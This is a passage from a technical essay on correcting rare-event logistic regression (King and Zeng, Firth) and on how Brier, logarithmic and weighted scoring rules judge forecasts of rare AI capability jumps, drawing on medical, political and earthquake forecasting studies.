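| Probability of failure, Brazil | 72% | 11% |
| Probability of failure, Somalia | 45% | 4% |
| Cut-off for predicting failure | 26% | 1.6% |

Allowing for rounding, all three rows imply that the reported odds were about 21 times too high. If a quarter of the sample were failures, as in the Task Force's later study, that factor corresponds to a true failure rate of about 1.6%.

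The correction lowers the forecasts and the cut-off together, so the Task Force would have issued the same warnings. But the lower cut-off implies a different judgement about how bad it is to miss a failure. A cut-off of *p* makes sense if a miss is (1 − *p*) / *p* times as bad as a false alarm. A 26% cut-off implies that a miss is about three times as bad, but the true cut-off of 1.6% implies about 60 times. King and Zeng suspect that the Task Force may have intended a ratio of three, but add that even 60 might be too low for people who live in the countries at risk.

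King and Zeng also tried to improve the forecasts themselves by combining 13 neural networks, adding variables and filling in missing data with a better method. They needed all these changes to beat the corrected Task Force model at every weighting of misses against false alarms. The intercept correction changed the results most, followed by the neural networks. The Task Force later found that neural networks added little, so the case for the correction is stronger than the case for the networks.

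The correction matters only for researchers who sample this way. In *Alternative Models of Dynamics in Binary Time-Series–Cross-Section Models*, Beck, Epstein and colleagues (2001) studied the same failures with data on all countries, so they did not need the correction. They agreed with King and Zeng that the most important test is how well a model forecasts cases outside the data used to fit it.

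### Making the same mistake on purpose

Many people who build prediction models worry that a model trained on data with few events will learn to predict "no" every time, so they discard non-events, duplicate events or create artificial ones until the two groups are equal in size. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this practice on data from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour on or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. They trained models on four-fifths of the patients, with and without rebalancing, and tested them on the rest.

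Rebalancing didn't help the models distinguish malignant tumours from benign ones. Given one of each at random, every version gave the malignant one the higher risk about 79% or 80% of the time. But the rebalanced models greatly overstated the risk, by 1.32 to 1.50 on the log-odds scale. Malignant tumours were 19.2% of the training data before rebalancing and half of it afterwards, so King and Zeng's formula predicts an overstatement of ln(0.808 / 0.192), or 1.44, when the correction is left out.

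The researchers could get the benefit of rebalancing just by moving the cut-off. The model trained on the original data caught only 31% of the malignant tumours with a cut-off of 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 19.2% let it catch about as many as the rebalanced models, which found roughly seven in ten and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the benign ones. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that imbalance is "not a problem in itself".

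Rebalancing first and correcting the probabilities afterwards can still leave them inaccurate. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully remove the error.

### Too few events

Even in a complete sample, maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the log-odds of a rare event when there are few events. King and Zeng illustrate this with one predictor, where higher values mean higher risk. Thousands of non-events show clearly how high the predictor can go without an event, but the lowest value among a handful of events is nearly always above the lowest value at which an event can occur. The model therefore places the line between the two groups too close to the events.

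For a simple model with the slope fixed at 1, they give an approximate formula for the error in the intercept, where *n* is the number of cases and *m* is the average probability of an event:

error in *b*₀ ≈ (*m* − 0.5) / (*n* × *m* × (1 − *m*))

When events are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events, and the number of non-events hardly matters. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point against researchers who worry about the percentage of events. The last column applies King and Zeng's formula to Allison's examples:

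| Events | Cases | Share | Error in the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | −0.025 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 2% | −0.002 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 2% | −0.0002 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% | −0.025 |

An error of −0.025 makes the odds only 2.5% too low, but models that also have to estimate slopes can have much larger errors. King and Zeng simulated such models and measured the largest difference, across predictor values, between the probabilities from ordinary logistic regression and those from their own method. This difference averaged about 2 percentage points with about 28 events in 1,000 cases, and 1.8 points with about 30 events in 20,000 cases. The difference barely shrank with twenty times as many cases because the number of events was almost the same.

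King and Zeng's method has two steps. They first estimate the error in every coefficient and subtract it. They then allow for the uncertainty that remains by adding an amount to each probability:

(0.5 − *p*) × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *V*

Here *V* is the variance of the estimated log-odds. If *p* is 5% and *V* is 1, the formula adds 2.1 points, giving 7.1%. This correction is needed because equal errors in the log-odds cause unequal errors in the probability. If the log-odds could be 1 too high or 1 too low, the true probability could be 1.9% or 12.5%, which average 7.2%.

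The statistician David Firth had already found another way to reduce the error in the coefficients. Ordinary maximum likelihood maximises the log-likelihood, ln *L*. Firth's method maximises

ln *L* + ½ ln |*I*|

where |*I*| is the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data pin down the coefficients. King and Zeng found that Firth's coefficients almost always differed from theirs by less than half a percent. In samples of under 200 cases the two may differ more. According to *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, which summarises results by Leitgöb, King and Zeng's correction somewhat overcorrects there, while Firth's seems unbiased even with very few events.

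Firth's method also works when a predictor separates events from non-events perfectly. Suppose every event came after a warning sign. Maximum likelihood would push the slope towards infinity and give a probability of exactly 0% whenever the sign was absent. Firth's method keeps the slope finite, so the probability stays above 0% even though no event has yet occurred without the sign.

### Better coefficients, worse probabilities

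*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows that Firth's method pulls probabilities towards 50%, which makes rare events look too likely. In one example, the event happened to 5 of 100 people in one group and 1 of 5 in the other. Firth's method then has the same effect as adding half an event and half a non-event to each group.

| Method | Large group | Small group | Average |
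|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% |
| King and Zeng | 5.9% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Firth with adjusted intercept | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| Firth with added covariate | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

The King and Zeng row uses Puhr and colleagues' formula for that method. The method's average error is exactly twice Firth's. The last two rows show remedies that Puhr and colleagues propose. One keeps Firth's slopes and resets the intercept so that the average probability matches the observed share of events. The other adds a variable that distinguishes real cases from artificial ones.

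Ordinary logistic regression is fitted by maximum likelihood, which always makes the average predicted probability equal the observed share of events. Its probabilities therefore can't be too low on average across the whole sample. This seems to contradict King and Zeng, who say that it makes rare events look too unlikely, but the bias they corrected is in the coefficients. Their final step adds a correction to each probability. They knew this made the probabilities too high on average, and noted that subtracting the same amount would make them roughly unbiased. They added it because the typical error was smaller in their simulations.

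Puhr and colleagues found the opposite. In 45 simulated settings, King and Zeng's preferred method was the worst or nearly the worst on typical error as well as bias. The number of predictors probably explains much of this disagreement. King and Zeng's main simulations had one predictor, while Puhr and colleagues used ten. With *k* events, *N* cases and *q* predictors, Firth's average probability is roughly:

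(*k* + (*q* + 1) / 2) / (*N* + *q* + 1)

With 25 events, 500 cases and ten predictors, the formula gives 30.5 / 511, or 6.0% instead of 5%. That is 19.4% too high, the same as the largest error in the simulations. King and Zeng's method was 38.8% too high in the same setting. With one predictor, the formula adds only one event to the actual count.

Ridge regression, which penalises large slopes but not the intercept, had the smallest typical error in all but one setting. However, it overstated low risks and understated high ones, which is a serious drawback for anyone who mainly wants to know when the risk is unusually high.

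### Three jumps in forty quarters

Suppose AI progress had three jumps in the last forty quarters, by a definition fixed in advance. The raw rate is 3/40, or 7.5% a quarter.

To put an interval around this rate, we need a prior, which is a belief about the rate before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and gives the same average as adding one jump and one quiet quarter to the data. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each, and its average equals Firth's estimate when there are no predictors. Both calculations assume that every quarter has the same chance of a jump, whatever happened before.

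| Method | Estimate per quarter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, 3 / 40 | 7.5% | |
| Jeffreys prior or Firth, 3.5 / 41 | 8.5% | 2.2% to 18.7% |
| Uniform prior, 4 / 42 | 9.5% | 2.7% to 19.9% |
| King and Zeng's preferred method | 9.6% | |

The largest difference between estimates is about 2 percentage points, while each interval is more than 16 points wide. The Jeffreys interval is equivalent to a yearly chance of at least one jump between 8% and 56%. Counting in months or days wouldn't narrow it much, because three jumps in 120 months or 3,650 days are still only three jumps, even though they look rarer and the dataset is larger. King and Zeng's formula gives an intercept error of −0.15 for quarters, −0.16 for months and −0.17 for days.

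Adding predictors makes the problem harder. Suppose a researcher marks the five quarters in which a major new training method appeared and finds that all three jumps came in those quarters. Maximum likelihood gives 60% for a marked quarter and 0% for any other, while Firth's method gives 58% and 1.4%. Firth's figures look more sensible, but someone who already knows when the jumps came can easily find something that set those quarters apart. If the researcher had chosen the marked quarters without that knowledge, chance alone would produce such a match only about once in a thousand tries. Allison mentions a common rule of thumb that a model needs at least ten events for each coefficient, so three jumps are too few for even one predictor. The advice under Allison's article to a student with two events among 214 cases is that "sometimes you just have to give up."

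An enriched sample would not solve this shortage. A study might compare famous AI jumps with an equal number of quiet periods and estimate a raw probability of 80% for a jump in the current quarter. To correct that estimate, we need the true rate of jumps, which we don't know. If the rate is 2.2%, the 80% becomes 8%, and if it is 18.7%, the 80% becomes 48%. King and Zeng mention methods for a rate that is known only within a range, but those also produce a range of probabilities.

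### Which cases are comparable?

The estimates so far all took the same forty quarters for granted. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*, an article on conflict forecasting from a University of California research institute, compares base rates to medical diagnosis. A doctor who sees a pale patient should first ask how often people of similar age, blood pressure and medical history have the feared illness. Doctors have many such patients to look back on. For AI, people can reasonably disagree about which past cases are similar:

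| Comparable cases | Jumps | Rate per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| The last 40 quarters | 3 in 40 | 7.5% |
| Only the last 20, if all three jumps came then | 3 in 20 | 15% |
| The last 40, if one jump was a measurement error | 2 in 40 | 5% |
| The last 40 on four measures, if the other three showed no jumps | 3 in 160 | 1.9% |
| The Epoch Capabilities Index alone | 1 in about 19 | 5.3% |
| The technologies in the AI Impacts study | 0.001 per trend per year | 0.025% |

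The first four rows use the invented record of three jumps, and the last two use real counts. AI Impacts used a much stricter definition, counting only jumps worth at least a century of earlier progress. Excluding its rate, the others range from 1.9% to 15%, a factor of about eight, whereas the choice of statistical method changed the estimate by a factor of less than 1.3.

A forecaster could combine a broad class with a narrow one by using the broad one as the prior. The estimate falls from 7.5% to 3.8% if the AI Impacts rate counts for as much as 40 quarters of evidence, and to 0.7% if it counts for as much as 400. No correction for rare events can determine the right weight, because that depends on whether AI resembles ships and explosives and whether the next few years will resemble the last ten.

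The corrections are worth making, but they solve a smaller problem than the one AI forecasters have. Anyone with an enriched sample and a known true rate needs the intercept correction. Firth's method is useful when a model would otherwise give an event a 0% chance only because it hasn't happened yet, provided the forecaster then resets the average prediction. A forecaster estimating a plain jump rate would do better to report the interval and defend the choice of comparable cases.

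### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Many common measures of accuracy depend only on how well a model ranks cases, so they can't reveal the Task Force's mistake, but the Brier score can. Andersen and colleagues tested rebalancing on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. It changed the models' ranking ability by at most 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it raised their Brier scores by 0.029 to 0.080. Those are large increases when events are rare, since forecasting 5% every time for an event with a 5% base rate gives a score of only 0.0475.

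The two kinds of measure gave very different results in *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a hospital study from Vietnam. One model flagged 11 of the 13 patients in the test group who died and correctly cleared 71% of the survivors, but the best Brier score of any of the models was 0.085. Giving every patient the group's average risk of 9.1% would have scored slightly better, at 0.083. With only 13 deaths, chance could explain such a small gap, but all the models overstated the risk, and the researchers attributed this to aggressive rebalancing.

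If Brazil's corrected probability of 11% was right, the reported 72% had an expected Brier score of 0.47, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of 11%. The expected logarithmic penalties were 1.17 and 0.35. The correction did not change Brazil's place in the ranking of countries.

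## What do the standard scores reward when jumps are rare?

The State Failure Task Force's overestimate for Brazil raised its expected Brier score nearly fivefold. A forecaster who makes the opposite mistake, and calls rare events almost impossible, loses far less on that score. Suppose a contest has 100 yes-or-no questions about AI jumps, and a jump follows 5% of such questions on average. Three forecasters enter:

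- A always says 1%.
- B always says 5%.
- C says 30% on ten questions and 2.2% on the other ninety.

C can partly tell when a jump is coming. On average, jumps follow three of the first ten questions and two of the other ninety, as C forecasts, so C is perfectly calibrated. B is also calibrated, but can't tell which questions are more likely to be followed by a jump. A can't either, and also underestimates how often jumps happen by a factor of five.

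### Expected scores

If jumps happen at a rate *r* and a forecaster always says *p*, the expected penalties are:

Brier: *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*²

logarithmic: −*r* ln *p* − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*)

For A, the first formula gives 0.05 × 0.9801 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.0491. For C, we apply it to each group of questions and take the weighted average, 0.1 × 0.210 + 0.9 × 0.0217 = 0.0406.

| Forecaster | Brier | Skill against B | Logarithmic | Skill against B |
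|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0491 | −0.03 | 0.240 | −0.21 |
| B | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.199 | 0 |
| C | 0.0406 | 0.15 | 0.157 | 0.21 |

Both scores rank the forecasters correctly. Understating the risk fivefold raises A's penalty by 3% on the Brier score but by 21% on the logarithmic score.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out a standard way to break up the Brier score that shows where these differences come from. The score equals a fixed amount for the uncertainty of the events, plus the forecaster's calibration error, minus a credit for telling cases apart:

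| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Credit for telling cases apart | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0475 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0491 |
| B | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| C | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0069 | 0.0406 |

A is four percentage points too low on every question, and 0.04 squared is 0.0016. Squaring shrinks small errors in probability to almost nothing, and when events are rare, even a forecaster who ignores them entirely is off by only a few percentage points.

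Calibration alone can't distinguish B from C, and in a small sample B will often look better calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won instead of 10%. The better-informed forecast still does better on both proper scores, with a skill score of 0.14 (Brier) or 0.43 (logarithmic) against the flat 1%.

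### Twenty questions and a lot of luck

These are expected scores, and a real contest can turn out very differently. If we draw only 20 such questions at random, the chance of no jump at all is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The table shows what the Brier scores would be if C had said 30% on two of the 20:

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0094 |
| One jump, where C said 30% | 0.0491 | 0.0475 | 0.0294 |
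| One jump, where C said 2.2% | 0.0491 | 0.0475 | 0.0572 |

If no jump occurs, the forecast with the lowest probability of a jump scores best, and the ranking of the three is the exact reverse of the true order. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking. If one jump occurs, C ranks first or last, depending on which question the jump follows.

Whether A or B scores better depends only on the number of jumps. On the Brier score, A beats B by 0.0024 on each question without a jump and loses by 0.0776 on each question with one, so A stays ahead as long as fewer than 3% of the questions are followed by jumps. On the logarithmic score, the break-even rate is 2.5%. In a contest of 100 questions, A would beat B about 12% of the time on either score. They would tie on the Brier score about another 14% of the time, when there are exactly three jumps.

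### How many questions would settle it?

To conclude that B really scores better than A, we need the observed rate of jumps to be clearly above the break-even rate. Suppose we want a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false verdict when the two are tied, and an 80% chance of detecting B's advantage. In the usual normal approximation, the true rate then has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors above the break-even rate, so the number of independent questions is:

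*n* = 2.49² × 0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 − break-even rate)²

This gives about 730 questions for the Brier score and 470 for the logarithmic score. The same approach works for the other pairs, although for them it also matters which questions the jumps follow:

| Comparison | Questions needed, Brier | Questions needed, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 730 | 470 |
| C against B | 720 | 410 |
| C against A | 650 | 330 |

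A two-sided test, which allows for either forecaster being better, needs about 930 and 600 questions to separate A from B. A contest with one question a quarter would take more than a century to reach 470 questions.

The normal approximation is rough here because so few of the questions end in a jump. The formula uses the spread of results expected at the true 5% rate. If we instead set the threshold for a verdict using the spread expected if A and B were tied, the same approximation gives about 540 and 310 questions. The approximation can also fail completely in a small sample. If there are no jumps, B trails A by the same amount on every question, so the estimated standard error is zero, and an analyst who relied on it would be certain that A is better.

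The questions also have to be independent. If the outcomes of 100 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as informative as the average of nine independent questions. AI questions are often closely linked, as the four in the 2022 tournament were, so a long list of them can provide little evidence.

A hundred independent questions have a good chance of showing that A's 1% forecast is wrong, but they would rarely prove that B's score is better. If A were right, four or more jumps in 100 questions would happen less than 2% of the time. At the true rate of 5%, they happen 74% of the time. It is much harder to prove that B's score is better because A's score stays ahead until the rate reaches 2.5% or 3%, well above the 1% that A forecasts.

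The same problem affects forecasts of common events. MacKay runs football prediction tournaments at the University of York and won the first one, which covered the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. The runner-up, a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, was 0.002 behind on the Brier score. MacKay calculates that the margin would need to be about 0.02 to be confident that the winner was the best forecaster, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

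### What earthquake forecasters found

Seismologists have the same difficulty with much rarer events. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability runs contests in which models forecast the chance of an earthquake in each small area, or bin, of a map. Some of these contests used the parimutuel gambling score, which treats each forecast as a bet against the other entrants. If *p* is one model's probability and *m* is the average of all the models' probabilities, the reward is:

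*p* / *m* − 1 if there is an earthquake

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*) − 1 if there is not

This avoids choosing a reference forecast, because each model is scored against the average. But *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proves that the score is proper only when exactly two models are scored directly against each other. With three or more, a model can have a higher expected score than one that gives the true probabilities.

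Suppose a third forecaster, who always says 15%, joins A and B. The average forecast is now 7%, above the true rate of 5%. The expected rewards are 0.018 for A, 0.006 for B and −0.025 for the third forecaster, so A beats B even though B is exactly right. If the third forecaster always says 0.5% instead, the average falls below the true rate and B wins. One forecaster can therefore change the order of the other two. The Brier and logarithmic scores don't have this problem, because each forecaster's score depends only on their own forecast and the outcome.

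Serafini and colleagues also asked how often a contest gives a verdict at all. They compared a forecast of 0.1% per bin with one of 0.033% over 10,000 bins, and declared a winner only if a 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. To avoid the normal approximation, they calculated the interval from exact probabilities for the number of earthquakes. When 0.1% was the true rate, the results were:

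| Score | No verdict | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| Logarithmic | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| Gambling score, each model against a reference forecast of 0.5% | 67% | almost 0% | 33% |

At that rate, ten thousand bins contain only about ten earthquakes. The proper scores usually couldn't distinguish between forecasts that differed threefold, though they almost never favored the wrong one. The gambling score favored the wrong one a third of the time.

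We can apply the exact method to A and B too. With 100 questions, we would conclude that B is better on the Brier score only if there were at least eight jumps, which has a 13% chance. On the logarithmic score, seven jumps would be enough, which has a 23% chance. We could never conclude that A is better, because even a contest with no jumps is compatible with a jump rate of up to 3.6%. The exact method therefore avoids the complacent conclusion in A's favor that the normal approximation would have given.

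In a more realistic test based on a map of Italy, Serafini and colleagues found that the normal approximation worked tolerably for the logarithmic score but not for the Brier score. They also warn that treating the bins as independent overstates the strength of the evidence, because earthquakes cluster in space and time.

### The case against the Brier score

Meteorologists have long disagreed about which of the two scores to use. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, imagines an event with a 10% chance and two forecasts, 0% and 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the 0% forecast scores better. Jewson calls that forecast a disaster because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, while 25% is only a bit high. He argues that forecasters should stop using the Brier score and instead compare the probabilities that forecasts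 gave to the observed outcomes, which is what the logarithmic score measures.

The Brier score behaves this way because it depends only on the size of the error in percentage points. As *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out, it doesn't distinguish an overestimate from an underestimate of the same size. For an event with a 5% chance, we can work out which overestimate is as costly as each underestimate:

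| Underestimate | Equally costly overestimate, Brier | Equally costly overestimate, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 25% |
| 0% | 10% | none below 100% |

On the Brier score, a sceptic who says jumps are impossible beats anyone who gives them more than a 10% chance. On the logarithmic score, a forecaster can overestimate the chance by more and still beat the sceptic, and this margin grows as the sceptic's forecast approaches zero.

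The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the true chance is 1%, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% raises the expected Brier score by 0.8% and the expected logarithmic score by 25%. In MacKay's analysis, an error of *d* adds *d*² to the expected Brier score whatever the true probability *p*, but a small error adds about *d*² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)) to the expected logarithmic score. The same error in percentage points therefore adds about five times as much to the logarithmic score at 5% as at 50%, and about 25 times as much at 1%. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) gives this sensitivity to small probabilities as a reason to use a logarithmic score for rare events.

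In *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, Benedetti (2010) requires a score to be additive, to be strictly proper (so that only the true belief gets the best expected score), and to depend only on what was observed. Benedetti shows that only the logarithmic score meets all three requirements.

The third requirement matters only when a question has more than two possible outcomes, because the Brier score then also depends on how a forecaster divided the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. On a yes-or-no question, the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other, so MacKay notes that this objection to the Brier score doesn't apply.

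Under the Brier score, the way the organisers divide up a question still affects how much it counts. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a new training method and a 25% chance that it will cause a jump if it appears, which makes 5% overall. If both happen, the Brier penalty is 0.90 if the contest asks one question and 1.20 if it asks two. The logarithmic penalty is 3.00 in either case because it is additive.

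### The case for keeping it

Jewson writes that the likelihood favours the 25% forecast in every sample, but this holds only if the event happens in the sample. If it doesn't, the 0% forecast scores better, because it gave the actual outcome a probability of 100%. When the event has a 10% chance per trial, ten trials pass without it 35% of the time. The logarithmic score penalises forecasts that give a jump too little probability much more severely than the Brier score does, but only once a jump has happened.

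The logarithmic score may punish a missed jump too severely, since no later forecast can offset the infinite penalty for a single 0%. MacKay's tournaments later switched to this score, and some players who gambled near the end finished with infinitely bad results. Organisers can forbid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. The minimum they choose then sets the largest possible penalty for missing a jump, which is 6.9 if the minimum is 0.1%.

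The logarithmic score is also more sensitive to mistakes in recording outcomes. Paleka and colleagues report that one automated method for resolving questions was wrong 1% to 5% of the time. Suppose the true chance of a jump is 0.1%, but the organisers record the wrong answer in 1% of cases. They will record a jump about 1.1% of the time, mostly by mistake. Forecasting the true 0.1% instead of 1.1% then raises the expected penalty by about 1% on the Brier score and 27% on the logarithmic score. AI measurements are noisy enough for this to matter, since a forecaster who correctly predicted no jump could score badly because of one faulty benchmark result.

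Forecasting organisations use both the logarithmic score and the Brier score. According to LessWrong's *Scoring Rules and Automated Market Makers*, all of Metaculus's scores are types of logarithmic score, and such scores may tempt forecasters to be too cautious, although honest forecasts still score best on average. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, uses the Brier score.

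For jumps, the logarithmic score with a minimum probability seems the better main measure, because a contest about rare events needs to detect the difference between forecasts of 0.1% and 5%. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score and calibration alongside it. If the two scores disagree about who won, the organisers should check whether one or two extreme forecasts caused the difference.

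### Scores that give more weight to low probabilities

The two standard scores are only two members of a much larger family. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, explain a version that Buja and colleagues proposed in 2005. Imagine many people who use the same forecast, each of whom takes precautions if the probability is above a personal threshold *t*. A missed event costs such a person 1 − *t*, and a false alarm costs *t*. The score adds up these costs, with a weight *w*(*t*) for each threshold:

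penalty if the event happens = ∫ from *p* to 1 of (1 − *t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

penalty if it does not = ∫ from 0 to *p* of *t* *w*(*t*) d*t*

*w*(*t*) = *t*^(α − 1) × (1 − *t*)^(β − 1)

Setting α and β to 1 weights every threshold equally and gives half the Brier score. Setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic score, which puts most of the weight near 0% and 100%. When β is larger than α, the score emphasises low probabilities and penalises missed events more heavily than false alarms.

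Merkle and Steyvers tested such scores on forecasts of world events, coded so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. On the Brier score, the crowd's average forecast beat 519 of 624 individuals, or 83%. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, or 53%. The crowd's advantage over its members therefore depended largely on which proper score was used. The crowd was good at predicting that things would stay the same but failed to predict some of the changes. Individuals had forecast change more often and so avoided some of the heaviest penalties.

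Applied to the three forecasters, that weighted score combines features of the other two. The table shows skill against B and adds a forecaster who always says 0%:

| Score | Always 0% | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Logarithmic | infinitely bad | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| Weighted, α = 0.4 and β = 3.45 | −0.73 | −0.22 | 0.30 |

The weighted score penalizes A about as much as the logarithmic score does and gives C more credit, but a forecast of 0% can't permanently ruin a record. However, it gives almost the same penalty to any forecast above about 70%, so it can't show whether someone was right to be 75% or 95% sure. This matters little if nobody ever has good reason to be so confident about a jump.

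A larger problem is that someone has to choose the weights. Merkle and Steyvers suggest starting from the relative harm of false alarms and misses, which corresponds to α / (α + β). When this ratio was between 0.2 and 0.8, they found that the remaining choice of α and β made little difference to the results. Scores for rare events will often fall outside that range, as in the example above, where the ratio is 0.10. The results are less stable there, so anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the forecasts can influence who wins.

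Changing the weights also doesn't add evidence when there are few jumps to score. Lerch and colleagues point to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that if one of two forecasters is stating the true probabilities, the most powerful test for identifying that forecaster compares their ordinary, unweighted logarithmic scores. A weighted score can still reflect what users of the forecasts care about.

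### Mixing rare and common events

A contest about AI will probably include ordinary questions as well as questions about jumps. Paleka and colleagues show how an average Brier score can hide skill on the rare ones. Suppose half of 100 questions are coin flips and the other half have a 5% chance. The last column adds the logarithmic score:

| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
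|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 0.149 | 0.446 |
| Perfect on the rare events, base rate on the coin flips | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| Moderately good on the coin flips, base rate on the rare events | 0.099 | 0.338 |

The moderately good forecaster has a Brier score of 0.15 on the coin flips, equivalent to being about 82% sure each time and right 82% of the time. On the Brier score, this forecaster easily beats one who foresees every rare event perfectly. The logarithmic score puts the two almost level, but in the same order. Organisers who want to know who can foresee jumps should therefore score questions about jumps separately.

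For the same reason, scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists comparing them as a common error, along with believing that a low Brier score shows good calibration. ForecastBench reports the Brier Index, defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, which makes such comparisons tempting. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives superforecasters an index of 70.6%. On our 100 questions, A would get 77.8%, B 78.2% and C 79.9%. B scores higher than the superforecasters even though it can't tell one question from another, because a low penalty is easy to achieve on rare-event questions.

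The index has another weakness with rare events. Because it takes a square root, the forecast with the best expected score can differ from the event's true probability. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper. They corrected this after readers objected, but replied that the distortion nearly vanishes with as few as ten independent questions. Their example gave each event a 70% chance. With ten events that each have a 5% chance, however, the best forecast for every event is 0%. With 100 such events it is about 4.4%, so the distortion becomes small only with far more questions. ForecastBench's rankings aren't affected, because it averages the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before taking the square root.

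### How the reference forecast can change the sign

The table gives the skill scores of A and C against four simple reference forecasts on the same 100 questions:

| Reference forecast | A, Brier | C, Brier | A, logarithmic | C, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, the status-quo answer | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| 5%, the true base rate | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10%, a base rate that is too high | 0.02 | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
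| 50%, a coin flip | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On the Brier score, A's skill is positive against "never", negative against the true base rate and seemingly excellent against a coin flip, even though A's forecasts are the same in every row. On the logarithmic score, the status-quo answer is useless as a reference because its expected penalty is infinite, so anyone who avoids 0% and 100% gets a perfect skill score of 1.

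The most informative reference here is the true base rate, which nobody knows in advance. Organisers have to estimate it, and because plausible rates for AI jumps vary widely, they may easily choose 10% when the true rate is 5%. A sceptic with no skill would then appear slightly skilled on the Brier score. The ranking of A and C is the same in every row, so an error in the reference does less harm when comparing forecasters with each other.

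MacKay adds that a skill score can stop being proper when the reference's penalty depends on the outcome. The effect is extreme if organisers calculate skill separately for each question and then average. Against a reference of 5%, they would divide the forecaster's penalty by 0.9025 after a jump and by 0.0025 after a quiet period. Mistakes in quiet periods would then count 361 times as much as they should relative to missed jumps. A forecaster who believes the chance of a jump is 5% would do best by forecasting about 0.015%. Subtracting the reference's penalty instead of dividing by it avoids this, because the forecaster can't change the amount subtracted.

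## Why not judge forecasters only by the jumps that happened?

After a surprise, people tend to look for whoever predicted it. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when newspapers celebrated the few economists who had foreseen it and asked how the others had got it so wrong. Blame can be just as selective. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public. A court sentenced each of them to six years, and Italy's Supreme Court did not acquit the scientists until 2015.

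The business researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using economists' forecasts from a regular *Wall Street Journal* survey, that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation when most forecasters expected low inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Fang argues in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that forecasters who overreact to what they see are more likely to make extreme predictions, so they also make more of the extreme predictions that come true.

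Suppose that 10 of 100 forecasters are reckless and predict a jump half the time, whatever the evidence. The other 90 are careful, and each spots 5% of jumps in advance. On average, 5 reckless forecasters and 4.5 careful ones will predict a given jump, so more than half the people who get it right are reckless. But if each careful forecaster could spot half of all jumps, an average of 45 careful forecasters and only 5 reckless ones would predict a given jump. A correct call is therefore good evidence of skill only where skilled people can usually see the event coming.

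### The alarmist's two good quarters

Suppose AI capability jumps in two of 20 quarters. Each quarter, an alarmist forecasts a 90% chance of a jump, and a calibrated forecaster says 10%.

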